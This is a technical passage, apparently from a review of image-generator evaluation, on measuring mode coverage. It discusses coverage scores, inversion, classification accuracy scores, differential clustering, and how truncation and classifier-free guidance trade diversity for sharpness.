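Nishankar and colleagues describe the experiment as mode dropping, but they deleted slices at random, which left a smaller sample from the same generator. The generator's true coverage had not changed, so a perfect estimate would have stayed level, and the fall in the Coverage score is also a result of the smaller sample. The experiment is strong evidence that improved recall depends heavily on sample size. For mode dropping, this matters mainly when a few samples remain from a nearly lost mode, as in the two-cluster example, because the balls around those samples then become very large.

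Another of their experiments shows how few samples it takes to raise the Coverage score. Replacing 10% of the generated slices with near-copies of real ones raised the score from 0.384 to 0.674, so 50 near-copies added about 145 real slices to the total covered. With half of the slices replaced, the score was 0.982. Capacity-aware coverage would have limited the gain in the first case to 50 slices, because it matches each generated example with at most one real slice.

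### How far calibration answers the critique

Räisä and colleagues concluded that all the scores they tested were flawed and that none could show whether a model was good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another. No score passed more than 13 of their 30 tests for diversity. Their data were artificial, but they argued that a score that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. They accepted that an imperfect score can be useful to someone who knows its faults.

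Salvy and colleagues propose Clipped Coverage, a score calibrated so that each value has a clear meaning. A score of 0.4 means the samples cover the real data as well as a set made of 40% real data and 60% worthless samples. When they mixed real CIFAR-10 images with pure noise, the score fell linearly as the share of noise grew, and none of the rival coverage scores did. They found similar results on ImageNet and on music recordings.

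That is only limited support for the calibration, because noise images fall outside every ball, as the calibration assumes. The outlier test in *CADMA* was harder because it replaced samples with real photographs from the wrong CIFAR-10 classes. Clipped Coverage had an average error of 0.045 there, compared with 0.189 for the Coverage score and 0.025 for capacity-aware coverage, so this test from a rival paper supports the calibration reasonably well.

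The results on the original benchmark are weaker. Clipped Coverage passed 14 of the 30 criteria, only one more than the plain Coverage score. Salvy and colleagues dispute some of the failures. In two cases, identical distributions scored 0.947 and 0.941, just below the required 0.95. They also object to a test in which the generator reproduces all five real modes and then adds as many as five invented ones. Räisä and colleagues expected diversity to stay high, but Salvy and colleagues argue that it should fall, because the total number of samples is fixed and each real mode gets fewer. Both positions are reasonable, and they rest on the same two meanings of recall that divide the results in *CADMA*. But even if all the disputed failures were counted as passes, Clipped Coverage would still fail at least 12 criteria.

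The calibrated value also doesn't identify which fault lowered it. A Clipped Coverage of 0.5 could come from a generator that drops half of the modes, or from one that covers every mode but produces noise half of the time. Salvy and colleagues scored a GAN trained on chest X-rays at 0.03, which they interpret as clear evidence that it is unfit for medical use. They are probably right, but a hospital couldn't learn from the score whether the missing images show a rare disease or ordinary lungs.

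New scores have tended to do best on their inventors' own tests. Integrated β-recall did well on its inventors' test with digits, but it failed both removal tests four years later and then had the largest average error in *CADMA*. Räisä and colleagues recommend probabilistic recall for detecting dropped or invented modes, yet its error in *CADMA* was five times that of Clipped Coverage. Clipped Coverage was the only coverage score to behave as intended in all of its inventors' main tests, and capacity-aware coverage had the lowest average error in its inventors' tests. Researchers design a score to fix faults they know about, and then test for those faults. Clipped Coverage's second place in *CADMA* is therefore better evidence for it than its first place in its inventors' tests, though *CADMA* borrowed its CIFAR-10 set-up from Salvy and colleagues, who invented Clipped Coverage. Outside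 researchers have not yet run a comparable test of capacity-aware coverage.

### Features, sample size and rare modes

All these scores depend on distances in a feature space, where a mode that looks distinct to a person may not be distinct. Räisä and colleagues tested this with two Gaussians whose centres were 6 apart in one dimension and identical in up to 1,000 others, and every score failed. With 1,000 shared dimensions, two random points from the same Gaussian are typically about 44.7 apart, and two from different Gaussians about 45.1. If only a few features respond to hats, for example, the balls around faces with hats may contain faces without them, and the scores may not fall for a generator that never makes hats.

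The choice of network therefore matters, and there is no agreed best one. Naeem and colleagues found that for digits and images of sound, a network with random, untrained weights gave more sensible results than one trained on ImageNet. Salvy and colleagues used DINOv2, as did *CADMA*. Nishankar and colleagues chose a network trained on medical scans. Given a random pair of one real and one generated scan, distance from the centre of the real data identified the generated scan about 82% of the time with this network, but 56% with FID's, which is hardly better than guessing. But they also cite an earlier comparison of sixteen medical image generators in which networks trained on ordinary photographs agreed better with experts than networks trained on scans.

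Even within one network, the choice of layer affects how sensitive the Coverage score is to missing samples. When Nishankar and colleagues deleted 80% of the generated slices, the score fell by 0.376 with features from the first layer, but by only 0.038 with features from the tenth.

Sample size affects the scores. FID changed by a factor of about 2.5 when Nishankar and colleagues varied the number of images twentyfold. Improved recall has no fixed value for a perfect generator. Salvy and colleagues compared two sets of 10,000 points from the same 32-dimensional Gaussian and got an improved recall of 0.78 and a Coverage score of 0.96. Räisä and colleagues found that many scores were still changing at 10,000 points.

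The Coverage score also depends on the relative sizes of the real and generated sets. Suppose a generator produces a mode at a tenth of the correct rate. If the generated set is ten times as large as the real set, both contain the same number of examples from that mode, and the mode counts as fully covered. A high Coverage score is therefore hard to interpret without both sample sizes.

Every score that averages over real examples has difficulty detecting the loss of a rare mode. If a mode holds 0.1% of the data, losing it can lower an overlap score by only 0.001. Salvy and colleagues measured the random variation of Clipped Coverage on ImageNet, and even with 50,000 images in each set its standard deviation was only just below 0.01, so a loss of 0.001 would be undetectable. They also showed that the score falls as a missing mode grows, by comparing samples of eight CIFAR-10 classes with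 a real set to which they gradually added trucks. By the time they had added 2,500 trucks to the 20,000 other images, however, the missing mode was no longer rare, since it made up 11% of the real set.

A large $k$ can also make a rare mode count as covered when the generator has dropped it. In a real sample of 50,000, a mode with 0.1% of the data has about 50 examples. Their balls can stay inside the mode with $k=5$, but with $k=70$ every ball must extend into neighbouring modes to include enough real examples, so generated samples from those modes can count as covering the rare one. The limit on the radius in *CADMA* may prevent this if the rare mode is well separated, but not if it lies close to a common one. *CADMA* used $k=20$ for its largest tests of image generators.

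Scoring each class or style separately avoids the dilution, as it does for likelihood, but this requires labelled real images. Without labels, one can look at the real examples that a score counts as uncovered. *CADMA* did this with 25,000 images from a StyleGAN-XL trained on CIFAR-10. The uncovered real images included old-fashioned aircraft and roosters. Ostrich-like birds had some generated neighbours but too few, and red cars had too many. Such a list is a good starting point for finding missing modes, but an uncovered rooster shows only that none of the 25,000 samples came close to it. The generator might still be able to produce a similar image.

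## Finding which content a generator cannot make

A coverage score of 0.9 does not identify what is in the missing tenth. Someone who wants to repair a generator or decide whether to trust it needs a list of the objects, classes or kinds of image it leaves out. Several checks produce such lists, and some also help distinguish content the generator makes too rarely from content it cannot make at all.

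### Counting objects in scenes

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied GANs trained on photographs of rooms and churches. They ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. They then compared the average area each class took up in the two sets. The table lists the main classes that were underrepresented in the generated images.

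| Generator | Scenes | Too little of | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | Bedrooms | Beds, curtains, cushions | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | Bedrooms | People, cushions, carpets, lamps | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | Bedrooms | Doors, wardrobes, people | 22.6 |
| Progressive GAN | Churches | People, cars, fences | – |
| Progressive GAN | Kitchens | Chairs, stove exhausts | – |
| Progressive GAN | Living rooms | Coffee tables, ottomans | – |

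Bau and colleagues plotted the shortfall for each class in bar charts and measured the overall mismatch with the FID formula, using pixel counts for each class in place of network features. Two random sets of 10,000 real bedrooms were 5.6 apart, so StyleGAN's score of 22.6 indicates a real mismatch, though a much smaller one than WGAN-GP's. The score does not distinguish surpluses from shortages, and it depends mostly on large objects such as beds, because a 10% error in their area involves far more pixels than the same percentage error for lamps.

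Area is also an imperfect measure of how often an object appears. A generator that included people as often as the data do, but at half their height and width, would produce only a quarter of the expected person pixels. The segmentation network may also mislabel a badly drawn person. A list of 336 objects cannot be used to detect that a style of architecture is missing.

The church GAN left out people but still produced fountains, which are less common in the data, so rarity alone does not explain which objects it drops. Bau and colleagues suggest that it omits objects that are hard to generate.

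### Searching for a real photograph

An object that never turns up in 10,000 samples may still be within the generator's reach. Inversion tests this more directly. It takes a real photograph $x$ and searches for the hidden vector whose output comes closest to it:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z\, \ell\big(G(z),\, x\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between two images. If the photograph has people in front of a church and the closest output is the same church without them, the generator probably cannot make that scene.

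The simplest use of inversion is to compute a single score. The Unrolled GAN and VEEGAN papers, which introduced methods for training GANs to keep more modes, averaged the squared error between each real image and the generator's best match. Like an average log-likelihood, this score can hide a dropped mode, because slightly closer matches elsewhere offset the poor ones. Longer hidden vectors also lower the error, as Huang and colleagues found, whether or not the generator gains any modes. The worst reconstructions, or the average error within each class, are more informative.

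Inversion also doesn't measure how often the generator makes an image, because a search can find a hidden vector that random sampling would hit once in a trillion draws. Detecting underweighted content requires counting how often it appears in random samples.

### When the search itself fails

A reconstruction may be poor because the search for a hidden vector failed, even if the generator can make the image. Gradient descent can get stuck at a hidden vector that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. Bau and colleagues tested for this by inverting images that the GAN had made itself, for which a perfect hidden vector exists. Direct search had inverted a five-layer GAN in earlier work, but on the 15-layer Progressive GAN it recovered neither the hidden vectors nor the images accurately. Failure of the same search on a real photograph would therefore not show whether the GAN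 could make that image.

Their solution was to invert only the later layers of the generator, $G_f$. These layers turn intermediate values $r$ into an image. Any image that the whole generator can make, the later layers can make from some $r$, so an image that is impossible for $G_f$ is also impossible for $G$. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each layer, train a small network to undo it, using generated examples for which the layer's input is known. Chain these networks together and fine-tune the result. This gives an encoder $E$ that turns an image into a hidden vector.
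2. For a real photograph $x$, compute the first guess $z_0 = E(x)$ and pass it through the early layers to get starting values for $r$.
3. Improve $r$ by adding a small correction $\delta_i$ after each early layer. The search minimises
$$\ell\big(x,\, G_f(r)\big) + \lambda\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2,$$
where $\ell$ compares both the pixels and the features from a pretrained network.

On 100 generated images, this method recovered the intermediate values and the pixels with an accuracy above 99%. In its reconstructions of real photographs, the GAN left out large human figures and the bars of fences rather than drawing them badly. The church generator also lost some architectural styles but preserved the overall geometry of the buildings. Recovering that geometry is further evidence that the search was working.

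The control on generated images is less conclusive for objects the GAN rarely generates, which are the ones in question. The encoder trains on the GAN's own output, so if that output contains almost no people, the search will start from a poor guess for a photograph full of them. No generated image can test this case. The penalty on the corrections is another weakness, because it keeps $r$ close to the first guess, and showing that $G$ cannot make an image requires a search over every possible $r$. The reconstructions are therefore strong evidence of missing content, but not proof. Repeating the search from several starting points would strengthen this evidence. Wu and colleagues did something similar for digits with annealed importance sampling.

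A good reconstruction is also ambiguous, because $G_f$ can make images that the whole generator cannot. To show that the generator can make an image, one has to find a hidden vector $z$ that produces it, so Bau and colleagues recommend running the stricter search over $z$ as well. If the easier search over $r$ fails, that suggests the generator cannot make the image.

### Inverting diffusion models

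Inversion is informative for GANs because most images have no hidden vector that reproduces them. In a diffusion model, the probability flow ODE is reversible, so every image has a noise vector that reproduces it up to numerical error, even an image the model would almost never generate. A near-perfect reconstruction from a diffusion model is therefore no evidence of coverage. Coverage has to be judged from the image's likelihood, which has the limitations already described.

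The decoder of a latent diffusion model can still be tested on its own. The model removes noise from a compressed version of an image, and the decoder turns the result into pixels. The decoder is like the later layers of the GAN, since the model cannot make anything that the decoder cannot. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compressed and decoded real photographs with the autoencoders of three well-known models. They trained a classifier on the results and tested it on unaltered photographs. Its accuracy was between 69.7% and 70.6%, compared with 73.0% for a classifier trained on the original photographs. When they filtered the images to leave only fine detail, the drop was much larger, from 51.6% to about 37%. The decoders seem to lose fine detail but few kinds of object. If these models drop whole kinds of object, it probably happens in the diffusion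 stage, which this experiment does not test.

### Training a classifier on generated images

To test a generator as a whole, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every image in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class. They trained a standard classifier (ResNet-50) on the generated images and tested it on real photographs. The percentage it classified correctly is the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS). If a generator makes every balloon red and sets it in a blue sky, a classifier trained on its images may fail to recognise other balloons.

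| Training images | Image size | CAS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 256 × 256 | 73.1% | 2.5 |
| BigGAN-deep (GAN) | 256 × 256 | 42.7% | 11.8 |
| VQ-VAE-2 (a kind of VAE) | 256 × 256 | 54.8% | 38.1 |
| Real | 128 × 128 | 68.8% | 1.6 |
| BigGAN-deep (GAN) | 128 × 128 | 40.6% | 4.2 |
| HAM (autoregressive) | 128 × 128 | 54.1% | 46.1 |

The GAN had a much better FID at both sizes, but the two models trained on likelihood or something close to it had a better CAS. The CAS result did not hold on CIFAR-10, where two GANs scored 71.9% and 76.4% and an autoregressive model trained by maximum likelihood scored 64.0%.

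Accuracy on individual classes shows where each generator failed. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised none of the real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. ImageNet has 50 test photographs per class, so its true accuracy on each of these is probably below 6%. For six classes, including red fox, strawberry and African elephant, training on the generated images gave slightly higher accuracy than training on real ones. VQ-VAE-2 had no class with zero accuracy and beat BigGAN-deep in 87.6% of classes. Its worst classes were guillotine and fur coat.

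Ravuri and Vinyals also trained a classifier on real images that VQ-VAE-2 had encoded and decoded, and it reached 69.9% accuracy. The decoder therefore accounts for about 3 of the 18 points that separate VQ-VAE-2 from real images. The other 15 arise when the model generates new images instead of reconstructing existing ones.

Another of their experiments shows how strongly CAS responds to variety. Restricting BigGAN-deep's hidden vectors to a narrow range around zero makes its images more alike but easier to recognise. With the narrowest range they tried, CAS fell from 42.7% to 5.1%, which poor image quality cannot explain because the Inception Score rose from 109 to 339.

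Still, a high CAS does not guarantee good coverage. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator could match the real data by memorising its training set. In principle, a generator that mixed realistic images with noise could also match it, as long as the noise looked nothing like those images. The test also requires only that the classifier can tell the classes apart. If a generator made 2s with corners but never with loops, a classifier might still recognise looped 2s because they look even less like any other digit. CAS can therefore miss gaps within a class. It also does not measure class proportions, because the experimenter chooses how many images of each class to generate.

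### What the test finds in newer generators

By 2023, the classification accuracy score (CAS) of generated data was close to that of real data. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) fine-tuned Google's text-to-image model Imagen on ImageNet and reached a CAS of 69.2%.

Models used without such fine-tuning do much worse, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that newer ones tend to do worse than older ones. They tested thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, using each to generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. When the prompts contained only the class name, classifiers trained on newer models' images were less accurate on real photographs, although the newer models followed prompts better. Models whose images had higher Coverage scores also tended to train better classifiers.

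A fall in accuracy on ImageNet may have a cause other than mode dropping, because these models were trained on images from the web, which may differ in content from ImageNet's. An earlier study that Adamkiewicz and colleagues cite partly addresses this objection by comparing images made by Stable Diffusion with real images retrieved from the model's own training data. The real images consistently trained better classifiers, so the training data held useful content that the generated images lacked.

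The losses are especially large in models distilled from slower ones to generate an image in a few steps. Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Useful*, measured these losses and then recovered much of the lost accuracy. They trained a small update to the distilled model's first step so that it produced a half-finished image like the slower model's. The distilled model, without the update, then completed the image. The table gives accuracy on all thousand ImageNet classes after training on 1,281 generated images per class.

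| Model | Fast model as released | With the new first step | Slow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein | 8.4% | 34.2% | 37.2% |
| SD-Turbo | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.1% |

Missing variety is the most likely explanation for the low scores in the first column. The released and adapted models used the same prompts and the same final steps, so neither misleading prompts nor the final steps can account for the difference. Bartkowiak and colleagues also found that using 1,281 images per class from the released FLUX.2-klein instead of 100 made little difference to accuracy, while the adapted model benefited from a larger set. More images should help only if they add something new, rather than all being variations on one picture.

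### Missing variety, wrong labels and poor images

A classifier trained on generated images can fail because the images show the wrong thing, even when they are varied enough. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) describes ambiguous class names that produce pictures of a different object, as could happen with "crane", and other prompts that produce the right object in the wrong style, such as a drawing instead of a photograph. Wrong labels in the generator's training data have a similar effect. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 made images that matched the requested class less often as the share of wrong labels grew, while FID stayed fairly stable. The overall range of images had apparently changed little, but a classifier trained on them would have learned the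 wrong labels.

Reversing the test helps detect such errors. A classifier trained on real photographs labels the generated images. If it often disagrees with the requested labels, the images are probably wrong or unrecognisable. If it usually agrees but the original test gives poor results, the images are recognisable, and a lack of variety becomes more likely. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found this pattern for prompts that contained only class names.

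The pattern could also arise because generated images contain faint artefacts that a classifier learns to rely on. A classifier trained on real photographs would not use these artefacts, but one trained on generated images would do worse on real photographs, which lack them. To test this, Adamkiewicz and colleagues converted all the images to depth maps, which keep shapes but remove colour and texture. The accuracy gap between training on generated and real images became smaller. It was larger for a classifier that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so depended on texture. Unrealistic texture therefore explains part of the original gap, so that gap overstates how much variety is missing.

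Detailed prompts provided the clearest sign that variety also matters. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe each real training photograph and used the descriptions as prompts. Accuracy and the Coverage score both rose, especially for the models that had done worst, while texture hardly improved. These models could evidently make many of the missing images but rarely did when given only the name of the class. Someone who types short prompts will still miss those modes, but the remedy may be a better prompt instead of a new model. The descriptions came from real photographs, which someone looking for a substitute for real data would not have.

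### Finding missing groups without labels

Classifiers and segmentation networks can only find gaps in categories that someone has already named. Differential clustering looks for groups of similar images that are more common in one collection than in another, and leaves the naming until afterwards. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models*, describe a method called FINC. It starts with a similarity function like the one in the Vendi score and represents each image by a vector $\phi(x)$, such that the inner product of two vectors gives the similarity of the images. For each collection, it averages the matrices $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$. If the modes are well separated, the main eigenvalues of this average are close to the modes' shares of the collection. To look for missing content, one subtracts the generated average from the real one:

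$$\Lambda = C_{\text{real}} - \rho\, C_{\text{generated}}.$$

A positive eigenvalue indicates a mode that is more than $\rho$ times as common in the real data as in the generated data, and its eigenvector gives each image a score for how well it fits that mode. The highest-scoring images show what the mode contains.

Suppose three modes have shares of 50%, 40% and 10% in the real data and 55%, 44% and 1% in the samples. With $\rho = 1$, the eigenvalues are about −0.05, −0.04 and 0.09, so only the third mode stands out. With $\rho = 5$, its eigenvalue falls to $0.10 - 0.05 = 0.05$. It becomes negative when $\rho$ exceeds 10, because the generator produces that mode a tenth as often as it occurs in the real data. Even when the generator drops a mode completely, the eigenvalue cannot exceed the mode's share of the data. A mode with 0.1% of the data therefore appears far down the list, where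 random variation may hide it.

Zhang and colleagues tested FINC on two image collections whose differences they knew. One held 25,000 grey MNIST digits, and the other held 12,500 grey digits and 12,500 coloured ones, with a different colour for each digit. The ten groups that FINC ranked highest were the ten kinds of coloured digit. The test is equivalent to finding modes that a generator has dropped, if the second collection is the real data and the first is the generator's samples. Most of the published ImageNet examples instead show what generators make too often, such as koalas for the diffusion model LDM.

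An earlier version of the method, in *An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models* (Zhang, Li and Farnia, 2024), compared every pair of images and ran out of graphics memory above 10,000 images per collection. FINC approximates the similarities with random features and handled 250,000 images in 74 seconds. The larger sample size matters for rare modes because a small sample may contain only a few examples of them.

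Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for finer gaps. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image with a few concepts from a learned vocabulary. Theirs had 32,000 concepts, many far more specific than an object class. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a collection of web images used to train all four models they studied, and had each model generate an image for every caption. They then compared how strongly each concept appeared in the real and generated images.

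The four models made some concepts too rarely, including bird feeders and DVD discs. None of them reproduced plain white document backgrounds, even when the caption asked for them. Kandinsky also left out cooking pans, which the other three models could make. In all four models, the distribution of differences leaned towards concepts that were too weak rather than too strong. Some concepts may be missing because the captions didn't mention them, a problem that Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge for individual images.

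Rare concepts tended to show the largest mismatches. This fits the idea that models learn rare content poorly, though the church GAN's handling of people and fountains shows that rarity is not the only cause. Chance may also contribute, because each rare concept appears in only a few of the 10,000 images. Comparing two sets of real images, as Bau and colleagues did for bedrooms, would show how much of the mismatch is due to chance.

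The gaps were similar in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, with a correlation of 0.82 across concepts, but the correlations of version 1.5 with PixArt and Kandinsky were only 0.41 and 0.46. Comparing generators can therefore uncover some gaps. *PromptSplit*, a related clustering method, finds the kinds of prompt on which two models differ most. But comparison would not reveal the missing white backgrounds, because all four models lack them.

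## How coverage is given up for sharper samples

Image generators can lose coverage and gain sharpness at two stages. In training, a network that is too small for its data can spread its probability over all the data, which produces some bad images, or it can fit part of the data well and leave out the rest. After training, people can change how the model draws samples so that it makes fewer bad images, but this usually also removes some good but unusual images.

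### Limited capacity in training

Suppose the data come equally from two bell curves with variance 1, centred at −5 and 5, but the model can only be a single bell curve. The table compares two ways of placing that single curve with a model that has two curves. A sample counts as realistic if it lies within 2 of either centre, as 95% of the data do.

| Model | Realistic samples | Modes covered | Average log-likelihood (nats) |
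|---|---|---|---|
| One wide curve (centre 0, variance 26) | 39% | Both | −3.0 |
| One narrow curve (centre 5, variance 1) | 95% | One | −26.4 |
| Two narrow curves | 95% | Both | −2.1 |

As in the test by Theis and colleagues, maximum likelihood leads to the wide curve, and minimising the JSD or the MMD leads to a narrow one. The wide curve puts 44% of its samples between −3 and 3, where only 2% of the data lie, while the narrow curve misses part of the data. Any single curve has one of these faults, but fitting two curves removes both.

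Diffusion models can generate samples that fall outside the data distribution. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, trained a small diffusion model on two-dimensional data shaped like a branching tree, and many of its samples landed far outside the branches. They argue that training penalises a model heavily for leaving out rare regions but provides too few examples there for the model to learn them well. The model therefore covers those regions loosely, and some of its samples are broken images. They treat score matching as if it behaved like maximum likelihood, though the two are closely related but not generally the same.

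GANs tend to drop modes. The clearest evidence that the objective matters comes from Grover and colleagues, who found that the same network design produced better samples but had a far worse likelihood when trained adversarially than when trained by maximum likelihood. The church generator that Bau and colleagues studied shows dropped content more directly, since it left people out instead of drawing them badly. GANs plausibly get sharper images by using their capacity on fewer kinds of content, but neither study measured how the network divided its capacity.

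### Why VAE samples look blurred

In a VAE whose pixel noise has a fixed variance, the reconstruction term of the training bound is a squared error. The decoder outputs one image $\mu(z)$ for each hidden vector, and the encoder usually assigns some probability to that vector for several training images. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives the best output:

$$\mu^*(z) = \frac{\sum_i q(z\mid x_i)\,x_i}{\sum_i q(z\mid x_i)}.$$

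This is an average of the training images, weighted by how likely the encoder is to map each one to $z$.

Suppose a vertical stroke one pixel wide is equally likely to appear in any of five neighbouring columns of an image. If all five versions share a hidden vector, the output with the lowest average squared error is a grey band five pixels wide, with a fifth of the stroke's brightness. Its error is 0.8 per row of pixels. A sharp stroke in one of the five columns would have no error a fifth of the time and an error of 2 otherwise, which averages 1.6. The blurred image therefore has half the average error of a sharp one, although it looks like none of the data.

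The images share hidden vectors because the KL term limits how much information each vector carries, as in the VAEs of Datres and colleagues. A full sample from a VAE is the average image plus pixel noise, but people usually display only the average, which looks blurry rather than grainy.

Averaging may not explain all of the poor quality. In *One-Line-of-Code Data Mollification Improves Optimization of Likelihood-based Generative Models*, Tran, Franzese and colleagues (2023) added noise to the training images of VAEs and normalizing flows and gradually reduced it to zero. This improved FID, in some cases greatly. Training still ended on the usual objective, so at least part of the original shortfall came from difficulty in optimising that objective.

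### Lower temperature and truncation

The simplest way to get more typical samples from a trained model is to lower the *temperature* $T$, which means sampling from a density proportional to $p(x)^{1/T}$. For example, a temperature of one half squares the density before normalization.

If a density has two separate modes of the same shape, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, squaring it squares the weights to 0.64 and 0.04. The shape of each mode also changes, but in the same way for both, so the ratio of their weights is 16 to 1. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.94 and 0.06. If the modes are Gaussian, squaring also halves the variance within each. Sample quality improves because squaring nearly eliminates bad samples that are spread thinly over a large region, where the density is low.

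The loss can be much larger when modes have different shapes. Suppose two Gaussian modes each hold half of the data in 100 dimensions, and one has a standard deviation 10% larger in every dimension. Its density is lower because it is more spread out, so squaring the density reduces its share by a factor of $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, relative to the other mode. The wider mode falls from half of the data to less than 0.01% of the samples.

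A GAN has no density to raise to a power, so the usual substitute is the *truncation trick*, which restricts the hidden vector to values near zero. Suppose a generator takes one normally distributed number and produces a common mode when the number is below 0.84 and a rare mode, which makes up 20% of the samples, when it is above. If we redraw every number beyond ±1, the rare mode's share falls to 6%, and if we redraw every number beyond ±0.8, the mode disappears. But if the rare mode came from the middle fifth of the distribution, a limit of ±1 would raise its share to 29%. So the effect of truncation on a mode depends on where the mode lies in the hidden space, which need not reflect how common it is.

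Ravuri and Vinyals used the truncation trick on BigGAN-deep, sampling its latent vectors from a narrower range. This made the images easier to recognise but much less varied.

For a diffusion model, the closest equivalent to lowering the temperature is multiplying the slope of the log density by a constant. When Karras and colleagues tried this on their branching data, the samples concentrated in dense regions and left the outer branches empty. They report that in practice the method produces images with less variation, oversimplified details and monotone textures.

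### Classifier-free guidance

Most diffusion models instead use classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network $D$ takes a noisy image $x$ with noise level $\sigma$ and estimates the clean image. It does this twice, once with the class label or prompt $c$ and once without it. Guidance exaggerates the difference:

$$D_w(x;\sigma,c) = D(x;\sigma,c) + (w-1)\big[D(x;\sigma,c) - D(x;\sigma)\big].$$

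A weight $w$ of 1 gives ordinary sampling. A larger weight moves each step further from the image the model would make without a prompt.

The original justification was that the samples would follow the density

$$p_w(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p(x\mid c)\;p(c\mid x)^{w-1},$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $c$. This target already differs from a lower temperature. If both modes of a class are unmistakable, $p(c\mid x)$ is 1 for each of them, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 do not change at all. But suppose images in the smaller mode could equally well belong to another class, so that $p(c\mid x)$ is 0.5 there. With $w=3$, that mode shrinks by a factor of $0.5^2$, and the weights become 0.94 and 0.06. These are the same numbers as for squaring, but here the mode shrinks because it is ambiguous. If the ambiguous mode were the one with 80% of the data, the two would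 end up equal.

Guided samples do not follow this target. A sampler for $p_w$ would need noisy versions of $p_w$, but guidance combines noisy versions of $p(x\mid c)$ and $p(x)$, and the two agree only when there is no noise. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) worked out the consequences for a sampler without added randomness. In their first case, two classes occupy separate intervals. Because $p(c\mid x)$ is 1 throughout the chosen class's interval, the target is the same for every weight. Yet as the weight grows, nearly all the samples pile up at the end of that interval farthest from the other class.

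In the second case, the classes are Gaussians with variance 1, centred at 1 and −1. For large $w$, almost every sample lies beyond roughly $\sqrt{w}$. For a moderate weight, $w=10$, the computed path from a starting noise of 0 ends at about 3.5, whereas the target density peaks near 1.7. Only about one real example in 200 lies as far out as 3.5.

Chidambaram and colleagues also proved that however small the network's error, there are data for which a large enough guidance weight pushes nearly all samples outside the range of the data. The guided path first moves into regions with almost no training data, where a small error can prevent it from returning. This fits the common experience that very strong guidance distorts images.

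The result depends on what one assumes about the unprompted model. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* treats it as a single Gaussian, on the grounds that unprompted images are usually poor. The prompted model is treated as a mixture of Gaussians at equal distances from its centre. In the exact solution, guidance moves the modes apart by a factor of $w$, which exaggerates their features. It also gives extra weight to images close to the one the sampler would produce from zero starting noise.

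For two well-separated modes in one dimension, this solution implies that a mode with share 0.8 ends up with a share of $\Phi\big(\sqrt{w}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.8)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its share rises to 0.95 at $w=4$ and to 0.994 at $w=9$. Two equal modes keep equal shares by symmetry.

The paper proves that the extra weighting can concentrate samples only up to a limit, but under this formula a rare mode can still nearly disappear. In the paper's tests on prompts with two natural outcomes, stronger guidance increased the share of the outcome that appeared when the sampler started without coarse noise. Some images still showed the other outcome, even at high weights.

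### Guiding in part, or with a worse model

Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, traced mode loss to guidance at high noise levels. They built a one-dimensional example with two modes in the chosen class. With $w=6$ at every noise level, the sampler lost one mode almost entirely. When they switched guidance off at high noise levels, both modes returned. The example used exact formulas in place of trained networks, so neither limited capacity nor training error can explain the loss.

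The sampler sets an image's composition at high noise levels, where guidance pushes it towards a few standard layouts. Guidance helps at middle levels by making features clearer, and has little effect at low ones. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore apply it only at middle noise levels. For their largest ImageNet model, guiding 6 of the 32 steps gave the best FID.

Their example raises the question of why guidance improves images at all, since with perfect networks it could only do harm. Karras and colleagues attribute the improvement to the unprompted model fitting the data less well than the prompted one. For one of their ImageNet models, FID was 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without. The worse model spreads its probability more widely, so the ratio of the prompted model's density to the unprompted model's falls with distance from the data. Guidance pushes samples towards higher values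 of this ratio, and so back towards realistic images.

If that is the reason, the guiding model only has to be worse than the main model. Karras and colleagues replaced the unprompted model with a smaller, less trained version of the main model, given the same label, and called this *autoguidance*. The weaker model tends to make the same kinds of mistake as the main model, but more strongly, so the difference between their predictions points away from those mistakes. On the branching data, the samples moved close to the branches without systematically losing any part of the data.

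The table gives FIDs for two sizes of the diffusion model EDM2 on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels. Each entry uses the settings that gave the best FID.

| Sampling | Small model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 1.91 |
| Ordinary guidance | 2.23 | 1.81 |
| Guidance at middle noise levels | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 1.25 |

Karras and colleagues tested their explanation by damaging a good model. Randomly switching off 5% of its internal signals raised FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and guiding the damaged model with a copy that had lost 10% brought FID back to 2.55. Guidance gave a similar recovery when the damage was noise added to both models' inputs. It did not help when the two models had different kinds of damage.

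These results are stronger evidence for the explanation of why quality improves than for the claim that samples stay varied. Karras and colleagues take the lower FID as a sign of better coverage, but FID also falls when images get sharper, and they left precision and recall to future work. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured both and found that limiting guidance to middle noise levels mainly raised recall and left precision almost unchanged.

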